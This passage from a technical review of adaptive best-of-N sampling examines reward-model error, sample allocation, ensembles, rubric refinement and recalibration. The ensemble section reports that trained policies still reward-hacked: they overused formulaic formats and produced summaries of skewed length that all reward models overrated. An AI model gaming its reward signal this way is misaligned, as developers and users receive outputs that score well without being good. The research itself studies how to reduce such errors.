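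For the three versions that aim for a target acceptance rate, accuracy fell from about 32.5% at an average of 128 samples to about 32.1% at 1,024. The set-up suggests that the average rose because the cap on samples rose. If so, the extra samples went only to problems where sampling had not yet stopped, and they lowered accuracy on those problems. But the fall is small. Reported accuracies differ by up to 0.3 points even at budgets below 32, where none of the rules can stop early. The comparison also leaves out fixed best-of-N, so it doesn't show whether splitting the samples equally would have avoided the fall.

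### When the higher-scoring group is wrong

Step 3 fails when incorrect answers have the higher average score, which happened in 11.1% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined. In most of these cases, the incorrect answers' scores also had the wider spread. The rule then labels the incorrect answers as correct because their average is higher, and because their spread is also wider, it never stops sampling, even though accuracy falls from the first extra sample onwards.

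In the remaining 1.4% of cases, correct answers had the lower average but the wider spread. Accuracy on such a problem falls at first and recovers at large N, but the rule may stop before the recovery. To prevent this, Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only when the two means differ by at least one point. That would reduce the harmful cases to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of all cases where stopping could help from 71% to 57%. A one-point gap also means different things for different reward models. On the MATH problems described earlier, the average gap was 1.1 points for one model and 7 for another.

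These percentages come from labelled answers, so they don't show how often the fitted mixture separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It could instead separate well-formatted responses from badly formatted ones. Skewed scores could also trigger stopping. If all the answers to a problem are wrong and their scores have a long lower tail, the best fit may have the narrow higher component and wide lower component that the rule requires. Stopping would do no harm in that example, but the rule would not have detected any competition between correct and incorrect answers.

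### Caps and shrunken gains

Other corrections follow from the model $R = Q + E$, where the score $R$ is the sum of true quality $Q$ and error $E$. These corrections have not been tested. The examples reuse the two prompts that share 64 samples.

The simplest correction is a cap on samples per prompt. Capping both prompts at 32 samples forces an equal split, which raises the total true gain by about 3% if the wide prompt's extra spread is reward-model error and lowers the gain by about 3% if the spread reflects real differences in quality.

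Caps look better when the highest-scoring responses are worthless. In the version where this is true of the top 1% on the wide prompt, capping both prompts at ten samples gives a total quality of 1.72, compared with 1.60 for the adaptive split and 1.67 for the equal one. The cap uses only 20 of the 64 samples, so the scheme must allow the rest to go unused, which AdaBoN does not. Choosing the cap also requires some labelled data, because the point where quality starts to fall can't be found from the scores alone.

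Developers can also multiply each prompt's predicted gain by $\lambda$, the share of the gain that is real. Using the same $\lambda$ for every prompt doesn't change how a fixed budget is allocated, because every gain shrinks by the same factor. But it does make a stopping rule draw fewer samples. With a penalty of 0.01 per sample and a spread of 1, halving the predicted gain reduces the average number of samples from 38 to 21.

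To change the allocation, $\lambda$ has to differ between prompts. Suppose a developer measures an average error spread $\varepsilon$ on labelled prompts and assumes that it holds everywhere. Then

$$\lambda_i = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

which is larger for prompts with wider scores. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the two prompts get values of 0.2 and 0.8, and the rule gives 9 samples to the narrow prompt and 55 to the wide one, which is the best split if the assumption is right. But if the error spreads are really 0.5 and 2, the total true gain is only 2.35, compared with 2.70 without shrinking. Shrinking with an average error therefore makes the original mistake worse, because it treats all the extra spread on the wide prompt as quality.

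### Allocating with one model and selecting with another

A developer could also use one reward model to divide the samples among prompts and a second to choose among the responses. The benefit depends on whether both models have large errors on the same prompts. Suppose two prompts have equal quality spread, and the first model's error spreads on them are 0.5 and 2. If the second model's error spread is 1 on both, the uneven split lowers the true gain by 1%, compared with 3% when the first model is used for both steps. If the second model's error spreads are also 0.5 and 2, the loss remains 3%, even if the two models never overrate the same response.

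Samples can be allocated without a reward model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, Nguyen (2026) draws a few answers to every question, measures how much they disagree, and gives more samples to the questions with the most disagreement. The most common answer becomes the final one. Across five language models and five reasoning benchmarks, average accuracy was 2.3% higher than with an equal split. Reward-model errors can't affect this method, but it may give extra samples to questions the language model cannot solve, because those may also produce many different answers. It also requires answers that can be compared directly, which rules out most open-ended writing.

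### What a common percentile scale removes

The percentile scale of Jacobson and colleagues removes differences between prompts in the level and spread of scores. With exact percentiles, the two prompts in the example would get equal numbers of samples on average. This avoids the harm from spread caused by reward model error but loses the benefit from spread caused by differences in response quality.

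Converting scores to percentiles does not change how responses are ranked, so if the top 1% are worthless, best-of-N still returns one of them whenever the batch contains one. Correcting this would require replacing each percentile $u$ with $r_t(u)$, the expected true reward at that percentile. The expected gain from another sample would then turn negative where high scores no longer indicate high quality. Labelled data can supply an average $r_t$ curve over many prompts, but a prompt whose top-scoring responses are unusually bad would need its own curve.

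### Combining several reward models

The best-known way to improve the scores themselves is to combine an ensemble, meaning several reward models that score the same responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion, and tested three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

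- the average score;
- the lowest of the scores;
- the average minus a penalty, $\bar R - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_k)$, where $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models score a bad response 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score a better response 1.5. The bad response has the higher average (1.6 to 1.5), but the better response has the higher minimum (1.5 to 1) and the higher penalised average with $\lambda = 0.5$ (1.5 to 0.88).

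Coste and colleagues raised N to 12,500. With proxies of 44 million parameters, all three methods gave a final true reward about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%. True reward never declined with the two cautious methods, but it did decline with the simple average when labels were noisy. The cautious methods also helped with the largest proxies. However, like the study by Gao and colleagues, this experiment could not detect errors that the gold model shared with the proxies.

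In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues looked for such shared errors using human preference data for dialogue and summarisation. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs of responses, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

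When one reward model picked the best of N responses, models from other pretraining runs scored its choices much lower than models from the same run did. Larger models still showed this gap. Reward models that share a pretraining run therefore tend to overrate the same responses, so a developer who uses one model to allocate samples and another to select a response should use models from different runs.

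Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Neither type of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, helpful assistants still overused formulaic answer formats, and summaries became too long or too short depending on the reward. All the reward models in an ensemble gave higher scores to these features, so combining them did not remove the bias.

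Yu and colleagues argue that ensembles are impractical because organisations typically train only one reward model per domain. A design that needs less compute attaches several scoring layers to one shared network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three such layers did about as well as three separate reward models in reinforcement learning. But the layers also share the same pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues linked to overlapping errors.

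### What disagreement can tell an allocator

An ensemble offers something that a single score does not, an estimate of part of the error on each prompt. Write the score from model $m$ as

$$R_m = Q + S + E_m,$$

where $S$ is an error that all the models share and $E_m$ is specific to one model. Suppose the parts are independent, with standard deviations $\tau$, $s$ and $e$ over responses to one prompt. The difference between two models' scores then has variance $2e^2$, while the covariance of their scores is $\tau^2 + s^2$. With 90 responses from the exploration stage, an allocator could estimate $e$ to within about 7.5% without generating any more text.

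The models must use the same scale for this to work. They may also add different constants to a prompt's scores, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the lowest or median score meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by training the models to keep scores near zero. An allocator could instead subtract each model's average score on the prompt.

Averaging $k$ models reduces the model-specific part of the error variance to $e^2/k$, which corrects both the allocation and the selection. For example, two prompts with a quality spread of 1 and error spreads of 0.5 and 2 have score spreads of 1.12 and 2.24. If all the error is model-specific, averaging five models lowers the score spreads to 1.02 and 1.34, and a greedy rule would split 64 samples about 28 to 36 instead of 23 to 41. If the models share all their error, averaging changes neither the allocation nor the selection.

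The same limit applies to the estimate. Disagreement reveals $e$ but cannot separate $\tau$ from $s$, so a prompt where every model overrates the same responses looks like one with real differences in quality. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes that disagreement helps identify errors specific to one judge but not errors common to all. For training, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of reward models converges to the policy that true reward favours if the models are unbiased, but to a policy that follows the bias if they share one.

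Averaging more reward models helps little when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error spread by 23%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. The average correlation may also be a poor guide to errors in the upper tail. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a finding that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often all of them fail together.

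Some reward models estimate their own uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares designs that output a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$ for each response, with upper and lower bounds at $r \pm \beta u$. An allocator could average $u^2$ over a prompt's responses to estimate the error variance. This would work only if $u$ matched the actual size of the errors and excluded uncertainty that shifts all of a prompt's scores together.

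### Rubrics that separate excellent responses

Zhang and colleagues try to correct the ranking of the best responses directly. They first have GPT-4.1 write a rubric from the prompt alone. They then score a pool of candidate responses with the rubric and ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes the top two. They use the answer to add or sharpen a criterion, then repeat the process with the new top two. The candidates come from strong models because the model being trained rarely produces excellent responses.

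Refinement helped more when the pairs were stronger. One refinement using a pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised agreement with the judge on high-reward pairs from 40.3% to 42.2%, while one using a pair from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it to 45.8%. Four refinements with strong pairs raised it to 49.2%. On low-reward pairs, none of the procedures raised agreement by more than 3.6 points.

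The refined rubrics also gave better results in reinforcement learning. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses to those of Qwen3-8B.

| Prompts | Original rubrics | Four refinements with strong, varied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| General | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Health | 21.7% | 34.4% |
| Finance | 37.2% | 49.6% |

In longer training runs on health and finance, quality peaked early and fell rapidly with the original rubrics, but fell much later with the refined ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which may favour the method, although scores on separate professional benchmarks also rose. Zhang and colleagues did not test the refined rubrics with best-of-N.

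A rubric score alone gives an allocator no estimate of the score's error. Grading each response several times would measure the grader's inconsistency but would not expose a missing criterion, because every grading would omit it. Estimating the spread of errors would require independent judgements of several high-scoring responses to the same prompt.

### Recalibrated process reward models

Park and colleagues also tried to correct the overestimation they had found in process reward models. They retrained the reward model's final layer on counts of successful continuations from 500 mathematics problems, so that it predicts several quantiles of the chance of success instead of a single value. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. This produces a cautious estimate, which the true chance should exceed about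 90% of the time.

Recalibration lowered the highest expected calibration error among the six language models from 0.28 to 0.15 on MATH-500 and from 0.51 to 0.10 on AIME. Standard methods that rescale every score in the same way did worse, particularly on AIME. Part of the AIME improvement may come from low predictions on every problem, since the language models solved at most 14% of them.

Park and colleagues used the recalibrated model to set the number of samples from the prompt alone, and the original model to choose among the samples. This separates allocation from selection, although both models come from the same network. They set the number using the target rule described earlier, with a target of 99% and a cap of 64 samples.

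With the original model's overconfident estimates, the rule drew about one sample per problem, so accuracy was no better than without selection. With recalibrated estimates, it used 23% to 64% of the full budget on MATH-500 and was 0.7 to 2.2 points less accurate than best-of-64. Overestimation had caused too little sampling here, whereas the concern about wide spreads was that they would cause too much. On AIME, the rule used at least 91% of the budget, and accuracy changed by between −8.7 and +7.2 points. Most of that variation is probably chance, since there were only 60 problems and the rule drew nearly the full number of samples.

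Qiao and colleagues combine recalibration with an ensemble. Several scoring layers share one network, and a second network gives more weight to the layers that best predict success on held-out data. The method then shifts weight towards lower scores by multiplying each layer's weight by $e^{-r/\beta}$, where $r$ is that layer's score. If two equally weighted layers predict 0.9 and 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the weighted average is 0.55 instead of 0.70. If both predict 0.9, the average stays at 0.9, so this step doesn't correct a shared overestimate either.

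On four benchmarks of problems with images, the method lowered the average calibration error from 0.26 to 0.19. Average accuracy with best-of-16 rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, and removing either the reliability weights or the shift towards lower scores reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. With the adaptive rule of Park and colleagues, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 56.1%. This gain was no larger than with a fixed N, so it probably came from choosing better answers rather than from allocating samples better.

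Recalibration could in principle correct the allocation exactly. In the model with normal errors, it replaces the score $r$ with $\mu + \lambda(r - \mu)$. This keeps the order of the responses but shrinks their spread from $\sigma$ to $\lambda\sigma = \tau^2/\sigma$, the spread an allocator needs to maximise true quality. The correction works only if the scores are calibrated on each prompt separately, but the published calibration errors are computed over many prompts pooled together.

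Measuring $\lambda$ for one prompt requires true-quality labels for some of its responses. With $n$ labels, the standard error is about $\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)/n}$, so 25 labels give a standard error of 0.1 when $\lambda$ is one half. Nobody has these labels when a user sends a new prompt. A developer could collect them in advance for a training set and train a small network to predict $\lambda$ from the prompt, much as Damani and colleagues predict the gain in score. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.
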